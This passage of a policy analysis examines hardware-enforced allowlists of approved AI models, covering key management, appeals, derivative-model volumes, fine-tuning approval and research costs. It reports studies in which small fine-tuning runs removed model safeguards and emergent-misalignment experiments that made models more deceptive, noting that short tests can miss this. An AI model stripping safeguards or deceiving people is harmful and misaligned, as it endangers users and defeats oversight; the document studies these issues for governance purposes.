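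The expiry of Secure Boot's certificates caused relatively little disruption because machines kept running with weaker protection. A model allowlist that worked this way would let chips keep running any model on their last list, including models the authority had since withdrawn. If chips instead stopped when their list expired, a failed update would be far more disruptive. In a fleet of a million accelerators, a 1% failure rate would shut down 10,000.

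Most PC motherboards also let owners install their own keys or switch Secure Boot off, according to readers of OSnews. An accelerator could not offer either option and still enforce the allowlist, so owners with a faulty chip would have to wait for the chipmaker or the authority to help.

Microsoft could replace its certificates only because PCs store them in memory that it can update. Petrie's off-switches keep their keys in mask ROM, which protects the keys from tampering but makes them permanent, even if someone steals the matching private key or breaks the cryptography. A sensible compromise would be to fix only the root key in the chip and have it certify intermediate keys that the authority can replace. Petrie also suggests using different cryptographic methods for different security blocks, so that breaking one does not unlock the whole chip.

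When Microsoft replaced one of its certificates, it split it into two, one for other companies' boot loaders and one for the firmware on add-on hardware. A system can now trust the add-on firmware without trusting the boot loaders. An authority could use separate keys for models, adapters and the code that runs them, so that someone who stole the adapter key could not approve a whole model.

### Appeals and liability

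Developers need a way to appeal if the authority refuses to approve their model. Petrie leaves open who would decide on licences, and his off-switch paper treats the question as out of scope, so neither design includes an appeals process. The law would have to provide one. It would also have to oblige the key holders to sign if the developer won, because even after a court ruling the chips would not run the model without a valid signature.

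A fair appeal requires reasons for the decision and a reviewer who did not make it. But detailed reasons could reveal the evaluators' secret test prompts. The authority might instead give the full results to an independent reviewer and tell the developer only which kinds of test the model failed.

Withdrawals are more urgent because people may already depend on the model. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans could lose it overnight. For a minor flaw, the authority could allow time to switch to another model. For a serious one, it could suspend the approval at once but have the suspension lapse unless a wider group confirmed it within, say, 14 days. If approvals are short-lived, the authority can withdraw one by not renewing it, so the law should treat a failure to renew as a decision that developers and users can appeal.

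Liability affects how cautious the authority is. If an approved model helps someone carry out an attack, the victims can point to the approval. The harm from a wrong refusal is harder to see, because it falls on people who never got to use the model. An official who faces blame only for wrong approvals has good reason to refuse every doubtful case, especially with a long queue of models waiting. A certifier that developers pay has an incentive to approve them, and making it share the cost of any harm from careless approvals would partly correct this.

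Full legal immunity for the authority would remove the pressure to refuse approval, but also a reason to be careful. One compromise is to protect the authority if it followed its published procedure and make it compensate people if it did not. Approval should not automatically excuse the developer, who knows more about the model than the evaluators and may have withheld something from them.

It can also be hard to work out who caused a technical failure. During the Secure Boot update, administrators reported some faults that neither Microsoft nor the PC makers could fully explain. Dividing the four powers among several bodies would make disputes more likely, since each body could blame another when an approved model failed to load. A public log that nobody can secretly rewrite, like the one Apple keeps for its server software, could record who tested each model, who signed it and who changed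 the chip's rules.

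## Approving fine-tuned models and new training

Most applications to a signing authority would be for altered versions of existing models. Hugging Face's count is the best indication of how many there would be, although it leaves out models that companies fine-tune privately.

### How many derivatives there are

Hugging Face's *Models*, the site's own index, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August. Some of the uploading no longer depends on how fast people work. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's autumn survey, says that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September. (Repositories include datasets and apps as well as models.)

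The number of derivatives depends on the definition. For Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight model family, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face figure of 151,448, with 180 to 210 more added each day, and by the end of November the total had passed 170,000. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). An authority would have to decide what counts as a derivative before it could estimate its workload.

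Many of these files are compressed copies made by other people. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on ordinary computers. Qwen's own team published 54 of them. An allowlist that accepted compressed copies only from the original developer would reject the other 99.8%.

Fine-tuned models come from a much smaller number of base models. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* found that 52 of the 4,121 base models in its data accounted for 80% of all fine-tuned models. An authority could therefore examine the most popular base models thoroughly, but it would learn less about what people had built on them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees among 1.86 million models, found that model descriptions further down the tree are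 shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two alterations away from the original. For a merged model, the authority would have to trace more than one parent.

Some uploaders openly advertise derivatives without safeguards, which an allowlist is supposed to block. Of the 30 models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" (slang for having had its refusals removed) in their names. The site showed more than two million downloads for one of them, an image generator. The labels are the uploaders' own claims, and many users may want these models for uses no more harmful than adult fiction, but an authority could not assume that safeguards are rarely removed.

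### How long the queue would be

An increase of 530,000 models in about seven months is roughly 2,500 a day. If a share *s* of them needed a human review, and each review took five working days, an authority whose staff worked 220 days a year would need

2,500 × 365 × *s* × 5 / 220

reviewers to keep up. The table assumes that a reviewer costs $1,000 a day, or $5,000 per model.

| Share needing review | Reviews per year | Reviewers | Cost per year |
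|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,125 | 207 | $46 million |
| 10% | 91,250 | 2,074 | $456 million |
| 100% | 912,500 | 20,739 | $4.6 billion |

Only the arrival rate comes from data, and the five days is an assumption. Five days would be short for a serious evaluation of a dangerous model and far too long for checking a compressed copy. The total includes many tiny models and abandoned experiments that nobody would submit, but it leaves out private fine-tuning, which would add an unknown number of applications.

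The waiting time grows quickly if the authority has too few staff. Suppose 10% of models need review and the authority employs 1,000 reviewers, who can handle 44,000 models a year. After one year, the backlog is 47,250 models and a new applicant waits about 13 months. Interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face, so many approvals would come long after people had lost interest.

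The authority would also start with a backlog. Reviewing 1% of the models already on the site would take 207 reviewers about three and a half years, during which they could not review any new models.

The authority might save time by reviewing only popular models. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, which would leave about 44,000 existing models to review. But nobody knows when a model is uploaded whether it will become popular, and a criminal group needs only one copy of an obscure model. The authority would therefore need some way to approve most derivatives without a person examining each one.

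### Why training does not fit a list of files

Training creates a harder problem than the number of finished models. Every update produces new weights that nobody has approved, and the chip has to run the model with those weights to calculate the next update. A strict allowlist would therefore forbid training, even if it started from an approved model. Automatic approval would still be slow. A small fine-tuning run might make 1,000 updates, so taking one minute to approve each would add almost 17 hours.

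A rule that lets chips train unapproved weights but not use them would be difficult to apply, because every training step includes a pass through the model, which is the same computation as inference. In reinforcement learning, the unapproved model must also produce text throughout the run. It writes answers, a scoring program grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also read samples from unfinished versions to check whether training is going well.

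The authority would instead have to approve a process. For a fine-tuning run, this could work as follows:

1. The chip checks that the starting weights are on the allowlist and that the training code has a valid signature.
2. It hashes the training data and settings and compares them with what the approval permits.
3. It keeps the changing weights in protected memory. Long runs save copies in case of a crash, so the chip encrypts these copies and refuses to resume from any other file.
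4. At the end, it signs a record that links the hashes of the starting weights, code and data with the hash of the finished model.

The workload certificates Baker and colleagues propose could supply the last step. For pre-training, the chip would start from random numbers it had generated itself rather than from approved weights. The text the model writes during reinforcement learning would also need controls, because an operator might otherwise call ordinary use of the model "training".

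The record shows how the model was made, but not whether it is safe. The authority could sign the model automatically only if it trusted the process to produce acceptable models or if the model also passed tests at the end.

### Medical devices that change under an approved plan

Medical regulators already approve some changes before a company makes them. A company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and want to retrain it as hospitals buy new scanners. In the United States, it can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application for each one (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

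Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the plan's three parts. The manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. For the stroke software, the plan might permit retraining on images from new scanners and require the new version to match the old one's accuracy on a fixed set of scans. A change outside the plan, such as also looking for tumours, could require a new application.

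The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024 and issued the current edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance covers the agency's three main routes to market and includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). It is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical regulators has since finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt such plans.

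An allowlist could use the same approach. Suppose a ten-person firm adapts an approved model for veterinary clinics and retrains it every month on new case notes. Its plan could name the base model and training code, limit the number of updates, describe the permitted data and list the tests each version must pass. The authority would review the plan once. Each month the chip would confirm that the training run had followed the plan, and the authority's server would sign the new model if it passed the tests.

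The data would be the hardest part to control. The case notes change every month, so the authority could approve only a description of them, not a hash. It would need to check that the files matched the description without reading confidential records. If 50 harmful examples were hidden among 50,000 notes, an inspector who read a random 500 would have only a 39% chance of finding one, though it is unclear whether so few would have much effect among so many harmless ones. Today's records would not help much. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14% disclosed their training data.

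The medical precedent also works best for products with a narrow purpose. An evaluator can measure how often software finds strokes, but there is no complete list of what a general language model should and should not do. The FDA faces the same difficulty with medical devices that use generative AI, and published a discussion paper on them in August 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the agency's concern that open-ended inputs, and changes to prompts, safeguards or the underlying model, make a device's intended use harder to confine.

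One option in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a device reaches the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the monitoring might have to include the general-purpose model that a manufacturer builds its device on. The paper is for discussion and does not change current policy. An authority approving AI models could not easily take the same approach, because it could not keep monitoring an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

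### The European threshold for a new model

The European Union has also had to decide when an altered model becomes a new one, because its AI Act gives the "provider" of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting it. If every company that fine-tuned a model became a provider, thousands of firms would have those duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore apply them to a company that modifies a model only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

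According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, according to Freshfields, the limit is one-third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

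Even the lower figure is far beyond the compute used in ordinary fine-tuning. A single H100 performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would take about two years and eight months to reach it. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to qualify. When a modification does qualify, the modifier's duties are limited because they cover only the modification, as Slaughter and May note.

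The guidelines treat the original developer differently. An earlier draft would have counted a developer's own later version as a distinct model if the changes took more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The final version dropped this rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's later training, of any size, now belongs to the same model's life cycle. That makes sense for assigning responsibility, since the developer already has the duties, but it would be a poor rule for an allowlist because the developer could retrain an approved model completely and keep the approval.

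The threshold is also only indicative, and the Commission judges case by case whether a change is significant. Removing a powerful model's safeguards could arguably increase its systemic risk enough to qualify, even if it took very little computation. But a firm reading the guidelines would normally conclude that a small fine-tuning run created no new duties. A chip applying an automatic limit would treat such a run the same way, and no person would have a chance to consider the exception.

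### Whether small runs can undo safeguards

Gomes argues that this misses the most dangerous modifications, because they need almost no computation. In the 2024 experiments he cites, Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using only ten specially designed examples and spending less than $0.20. They also succeeded with Llama 2, an open-weight model. Both models are now old, but Gomes reports a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards within minutes.

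This agrees with the *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update. The evidence is strong for trained refusals but weaker for models that never learned the dangerous material, because a model can hardly learn a whole field from a short training run.

Such a run falls far below the European limit. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it processes. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the one-third limit corresponds to about 5 trillion. A run that reads 100 examples of 1,000 tokens five times processes 500,000 tokens, or one ten-millionth of that limit.

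Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. Removing a model's safeguards would probably take less computation than the veterinary firm's monthly run, so any limit low enough to catch the removal would also catch the firm's run. Compressing a model or merging two models needs little or no training, so it would stay under any limit on training computation. The amount of computation is some indication of how much a model might have learned, but very little indication of whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

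A compute threshold is therefore a reasonable way to find modifications that may have given a model substantial new abilities and to spare small firms the duties of large developers. But if a model's approval depends on its safeguards, a compute threshold is not a sound way to decide which derivatives the approval covers.

### Automated tests and signed adapters

Automated tests would suit small changes better because they check directly for the loss of safeguards. A developer would upload a derivative, and the authority's computers would run a fixed set of tests. A model that passed would receive a provisional signature for, say, 30 days while reviewers examined a sample. A test of 10,000 prompts with 500-token answers would generate 5 million tokens. This would cost about $22 at $4.40 per million tokens, the price 凤凰网 gives for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2.

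Mistakes would still be frequent because there are so many models. Suppose 1% of the 2,500 models submitted each day are harmful, and the tests miss 5% of those and wrongly reject 2% of the rest. The authority would sign more than 450 harmful models a year. It would also reject about 50 harmless ones every day, and a five-day review of each would take about 415 reviewers.

Someone could also make small changes to a rejected model and resubmit it. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance that at least one would pass. Limits on resubmission would help if the authority could identify the applicant.

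Signed adapters would make some of this easier. The authority would sign the base model once and each adapter separately, so it could withdraw a bad adapter without affecting other users of the base. After each update, the chip would need to check only a small file. But small adapters can also carry harmful changes, so each would need the same tests as any other derivative, run on the adapter and base together. The firm would also have to run the model with the adapter unmerged, which can be slower.

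### What each route would cost a small firm

The table compares the routes for the veterinary firm, which produces 12 new versions a year. It uses the earlier assumptions of $5,000 for a human review and $22 for an automated test, and adds the assumption that reviewing a change plan takes four times as much work as reviewing one model.

| Route | Who benefits most | What a harmful derivative could exploit | Cost or wait for the firm |
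|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review | Large companies with few, valuable models | Flaws that the reviewers miss | $60,000 a year, and over a year's wait if a backlog builds up |
| Automated tests and a provisional signature | People who publish many small variations | Behaviour outside the tests, and repeated attempts | About $264 a year and a few hours per version, with a 21% chance of at least one wrong rejection |
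| Approved procedure and data | Firms that retrain regularly in the same way | Harmful examples among permitted data | $20,000 and a long first wait, then the cost of the tests |
| Signed adapters | Firms that serve many customers from one base | Harmful changes in a small file | The cost of the tests, and possibly slower answers |
| Exemption by size or capability | Hobbyists and makers of small models | Abilities that the threshold fails to measure | Nothing if the model is exempt |
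| Licensed training facility | Cloud companies and well-funded developers | Weak monitoring or false information about the customer | The facility's fees, and the need to send it confidential data |

Exempting small models would remove most of the everyday burden. The AI Wire reports that models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. The research group Epoch AI has counted at least 201 models trained with more than 10²³ operations, and possibly 126 more, according to The Stack. An authority could realistically examine a few hundred models.

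But the exemption would have to depend on a model's whole training history. A derivative of one of those 201 models might take only a few minutes to make and would still have nearly all of its parent's abilities. If the rule counted only the latest training run, almost every derivative would be exempt. A limit on the number of weights would avoid this problem, though it would need to fall as small models became more capable.

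In a licensed facility, chips could run unapproved weights under supervision, and the authority would test the finished model before any chip outside the facility accepted it. This is the most practical arrangement for pre-training, which already takes place in a few large data centers. It is less secure for fine-tuning than it seems. Qi and colleagues weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, so the facility would have to examine both its customers' data and the resulting models. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more users within reach of auditors than a simple restriction would, though some would still go elsewhere to avoid oversight.

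The veterinary firm would probably do best with an approved plan, automated tests and an adapter on a well-known base. It could then release each monthly update within hours. A firm with a new idea each week would gain little from a plan, because each idea might need its own. Both firms would also depend on the base keeping its approval. If the authority withdrew approval of a popular base because of a serious flaw, it would have to suspend or retest every model built on it, possibly thousands at once.

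## Costs to interpretability and academic research

The veterinary firm wants every version of its model to pass the authority's tests, but researchers often need versions that would fail. To study why models deceive people, they may train one to do so. To find out what one part of a model does, they may disable it and see what goes wrong. One paper can require dozens of altered models that nobody else will use.

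### What common experiments change

Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its answers, often by changing something inside it and watching the effect. A chip could block these experiments by checking the weights, the code or both.

A researcher can test what a component of a model does by setting its output to zero and seeing what the model can no longer do. Setting the component's weights to zero changes the model's hash, so a check on weights blocks the modified model. Writing code that skips the component leaves the weights unchanged, but a check on code blocks the new code.

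Replacing activations shows where a model handles a piece of information. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs it on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, saves one layer's activations, and inserts them while the model processes the Colosseum sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", those activations help determine the location it gives.

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a layer's activations to push the model towards some behaviour. One way to make a vector for honesty is to subtract the average activations for dishonest answers from the average for honest ones.

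A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to describe activations as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone. Given activations *x*, it computes features *z* and a reconstruction *x̂*:

*z* = max(0, *Ex* + *b*)  and  *x̂* = *Dz*

Training adjusts *E*, *D* and *b* to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second the use of many features at once. With 4,096 activations and 65,536 features, *E* and *D* contain about 537 million numbers, and training changes them at every step.

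| Operation | Check on weights | Check on code |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a component | Fails if the researcher edits the weights | Fails if the code skips the component |
| Replacing activations | Passes | Fails |
| Adding a steering vector | Passes, unless the researcher merges it into the weights | Fails |
| Training a sparse autoencoder | Fails | Fails, because it needs code to record activations and train on them |
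| Training a small model from scratch | Fails | Passes with a signed training program, but fails with a new design |
| Making a misaligned model | Fails | Passes with a signed training program that accepts any data |

A chip with both checks would block everything in the table. The authority could sign a standard research program that includes these functions, but anyone could then use that program to change how an approved model behaves. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a review for the think tank CSET, describes a study in which minor edits to one layer of a model led to unaligned answers on subjects including biotechnology.

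### A study with 104 misaligned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it then suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares how eight open-weight models react to fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and incorrect financial advice. The study produced 104 deliberately misaligned adapters, along with benign versions for comparison. Its 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

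Under an allowlist, the researchers would first have needed approval for the eight original models. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August 2026 and the paper followed in November, so a three-month wait for approval would have kept the model out of the paper.

The researchers would then have needed approval for the 104 adapters. At five working days and $5,000 each, the reviews would have taken 520 working days and cost $520,000. Automated tests at $22 each would have cost about $2,300, but they should reject every model on which the experiment worked. The researchers would also have needed permission to run the models as well as train them, because they had to see how the models answered dangerous questions.

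*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that similar fine-tuning runs took 20 to 75 minutes on one H100-class GPU. A review lasting five eight-hour days would take 32 to 120 times as long.

Approving a plan in advance would suit this study better because its models, datasets and training settings were fixed. Advance approval would be less useful when each step depends on the result of the last. Individual reviews would also slow attempts to check the findings. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which tests whether emergent misalignment is robust, fine-tunes a 14-billion-weight Qwen model three times in succession. Reviewing the model after each stage would add 15 working days.

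Researchers often measure emergent misalignment with a single score from the same eight questions, but that score can miss harmful changes in a model. In the larger study, Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18. Models trained on a misaligned mathematics dataset also averaged zero, while deception had risen by 0.31. These figures are shares of the largest possible increase, so if a model had deceived people in 50% of its answers before this training, a rise of 0.31 would bring that to 65.5%.

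An authority using a similarly short test could therefore approve a model that had become more deceptive. The evidence is limited because AI judges scored the answers and the researchers trained each combination only once. But an allowlist that delayed such studies would also delay improvements to the authority's own tests.

### How far research depends on open weights

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 scientific papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Among the 2026 papers, 44.0% of those that used only one family of models chose an open-weight family, and 87.2% of those that used several included at least one open-weight family. These figures overstate how many papers needed the weights, because researchers can use an open-weight model just by sending it prompts.

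Miller and colleagues searched for papers whose research required model weights and found 258. Of these, 67% involved fine-tuning a model, 27% examining its internals, 27% compressing it and 16% modifying it in other ways, with some papers falling into several categories. Nearly 90% had authors at academic institutions. Research on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3 relied almost entirely on prompts. OpenAI's fine-tuning service let researchers upload at most 512 megabytes of data and choose a few settings, but it didn't let them examine what changed inside the model.

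Most of this work needs little hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied papers accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight, though only about one paper in six reported the number. Academic institutions accounted for 4,851 papers and companies for 1,425.

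Four GPUs would fit in one university server, but the count doesn't show whether a university owned them or rented them from a cloud company. The most common type was NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU. There is less evidence on consumer hardware. Most of the models Miller and colleagues considered had 7 to 70 billion weights and could probably run on one GPU or a small cluster. Only three of the 258 papers tested how models ran on particular hardware, and the devices included phones and a laptop.

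### Why prompts are not enough for an audit

An authority might let researchers query an unapproved model through a website instead of running it themselves. Auditors call this black-box access because researchers see only the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than this.

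An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who used such access to design images that controlled a model's output more than 80% of the time. An auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities it normally refuses to use.

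*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that black-box tests work on any type of model, give direct evidence of how the system behaves, and carry less risk than tests that require deeper access. It leaves open when an audit needs deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, because the minimum access for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

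*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends using open-weight models for scientific research wherever possible. It advises readers to be sceptical of scientific conclusions drawn from closed models, and says reviewers should reject papers that do not deal adequately with the problems these models cause. One such problem is that nobody can repeat experiments on old versions once companies retire them. An allowlist could cause the same problem for open-weight models. If the authority withdrew its approval of a flawed model, researchers could keep the file but would have no chip to run it on.

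### Debugging and performance counters

An allowlist that relied on confidential computing would also hinder systems research, the study of how to run models faster or on less hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that a trusted execution environment disables breakpoints, traces and counters so that nobody can use them to monitor or alter the protected program. Systems researchers use these features to find out why a program is slow.

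NVIDIA disables all performance counters on the H100 in confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. These counters record what the chip is doing, such as how often it reads from memory. Suppose two kernels each take ten milliseconds, one because it keeps waiting for data and the other because it has a lot of arithmetic to do. They need different improvements, but timing alone won't show which is which. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, confidential mode also blocks developer tools such as Nsight Systems, which shows how a program spends its time.

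The H100 has a developer mode for this work. According to ACM Queue, the GPU's attestation report shows when that mode is on, so an authority could accept it on research machines and refuse it elsewhere. If the authority refused developer mode everywhere, researchers would have to turn confidential mode off, and chips that needed confidential mode to enforce the allowlist might then stop working.

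A check on code would be a greater obstacle. Miller and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm that greatly reduced the memory and computation a model needs to process long texts. At least seven other papers in their sample used it. The algorithm's developers, like the weather institute's scientists, would have needed a signature for every version they tested.

Confidential mode is less of a problem for interpretability, because the researcher's own program runs inside the protected area and can still record activations.

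### Ways to spare research

Supporters of an allowlist could reply that it needs exceptions for research. Four are plausible, and each leaves some costs:

| Exception | Delay | Privacy | Independence from the authority | Researchers in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt small models | None below the limit | Nothing to disclose | High, though the authority sets the limit | Can work locally, but only on small models |
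| License research clusters | An application and a queue for machines | Cluster staff may see unpublished work | The cluster could lose its licence over unwelcome research | May need a partner abroad |
| Remote service with access to internals | A queue, and a wait for any missing function | The provider may see prompts, code and data | The provider can refuse an experiment | Need no GPUs, but do need a good connection and perhaps money for fees |
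| Short-term research signatures | One application, then renewals | The authority learns the project's purpose and which chips it uses | The authority can refuse to renew | Need their own GPUs and recognition by the authority |

Exempting small models is the simplest option, but it would distort what researchers study. With a limit of 10 billion weights, Domingues and colleagues could have used only two of their eight models and made only 26 of their 104 adapters. Those two models were about equally prone to emergent misalignment, with average scores of 0.22 and 0.24. The most affected model (0.57) had 14 billion weights and the least affected (0.001) had 27 billion, so the limit would have excluded both. A limit of 35 billion would have allowed 91 adapters, but would also have let the public run many capable models without approval.

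Licensed clusters are better suited to large or especially dangerous models, because staff can keep the weights on site. But a university group that now uses four GPUs in its own building would have to move its data to the cluster and wait for computing time.

A remote service could let researchers read and replace a model's activations without giving them the weights. Companies limit such access to closed models partly to protect their secrets, but a service for open-weight models would have no secret weights to protect. The service would handle standard experiments well, but a researcher with a new method might have to wait for the provider to add it or trust the provider with unpublished code.

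A short-term research signature would let a named team run anything it liked on listed chips until the signature expired. The team would not need approval for each adapter, and a leaked model would not run on other restricted chips. A 90-day signature would be too short for most projects in Hao and colleagues' survey, where the median project took 123 days. Other teams would need their own signatures to repeat the work.

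Researchers need someone's permission to use a cluster or remote service or to get a model signed, and that permission may have to come from the authority whose decisions they want to test. A group trying to show that an approved model is dangerous should not need permission from the office that approved it. A separate science body could grant research access, and researchers could appeal its decisions to someone outside both organisations.

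Researchers in poorer countries would have the fewest alternatives. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs available. Bengio and colleagues warn that without open weights, people in low-resource regions may miss out on AI's benefits. Small models that run on ordinary servers are often the most practical option for researchers in these regions, so the size exemption would help them most. A remote service could give them access to larger models if it were free and did not favour applicants from well-known universities.

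The least harmful combination is probably an exemption for small models, research signatures for most other work, and licensed clusters for the most dangerous experiments. But it would leave many chips able to run unapproved models. Hao and colleagues counted 611 academic institutions behind the papers they studied. If each held one research signing key, there would be 611 more places to steal a key from.

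## Chips the allowlist would not reach

Research exemptions would be deliberate gaps in an allowlist. Larger gaps would be hardware that never had the check, including millions of accelerators already in data centers and billions of ordinary phones and computers.

### The hardware in use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures AI hardware in H100-equivalents, dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures theoretical speed and leaves out memory, which often determines whether a chip can hold a model.

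By this measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI released its database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, a business newsletter, puts the total at 21.3 million for the end of 2025.

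Both figures will soon be out of date. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate that capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, 15 million in January would become about 50 million by the end of the year.

Voronoi's *Ranked* breaks down shipments for the last quarter of 2025. NVIDIA shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and the Chinese company Huawei 132,000, or about 3% of the total. Epoch AI now also tracks Cambricon, another Chinese maker.

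These counts cover only dedicated AI accelerators. They leave out consumer GPUs, which people buy mainly for games; NPUs (neural processing units), the small AI accelerators built into many phone and laptop processors; and CPUs, which can also run neural networks, but more slowly.

| Hardware | Size | Could an update add a check later? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center accelerators already installed | More than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 | On many chips, through firmware, if the owner installs it |
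| New data-center accelerators | About 4.4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, without Huawei | Makers could build the check in before sale |
| Consumer GPUs | Not in Epoch AI's count | Through drivers and firmware, but owners could keep the old versions |
| NPUs | Not in Epoch AI's count | Through the operating system, mainly on phones that restrict which apps run |
| CPUs | Not in Epoch AI's count, but present in every computer | Hardly, because the check would have to recognise models among all other software |
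| Chips from makers outside the agreement | 132,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei in the last quarter of 2025 | Only if the maker or its government agrees |

Firmware is the fastest way to reach installed accelerators, but Gomes points out that some chips in circulation predate any attestation capability. Owners can also decline an update. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), suggests bundling location-tracking firmware with essential security patches. Scher and colleagues expect this to work mainly on individuals, since a state with a secret project could do without the patches.

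A government could get a firmware check onto most installed accelerators by dealing with five firms. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the tracked capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The other 29% of the 15 million H100-equivalents, about 4.35 million, is spread among many more owners.

An allowlist would be harder to enforce on consumer devices. NVIDIA could add a check to its next gaming driver, but an owner who kept the old driver could still run every model that already worked. Phones are more tightly controlled. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that the iPhone's hardware already prevents people from installing unauthorized apps. Apple could refuse apps that load unapproved models.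 Most laptops let their owners run any program, and a program that can't use the NPU can use the CPU instead.

Personal computers do have some of the necessary hardware. CNAS mentions that many multiplayer games use a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, to keep out cheats. A game company can enforce this by refusing to let a suspicious computer join a match, but someone running a downloaded model offline doesn't need to connect to a server that could refuse them.

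CNAS would apply on-chip controls mainly to data-center chips, and limited ones to consumer GPUs if governments restrict exports of those GPUs. Ideally, it says, chipmakers would make their gaming chips less like their data-center chips, so that gaming chips would not need the controls.

### How long deployment would take

Ansari cites a timetable from Aarne, Fist and Withers of 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for wide deployment. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

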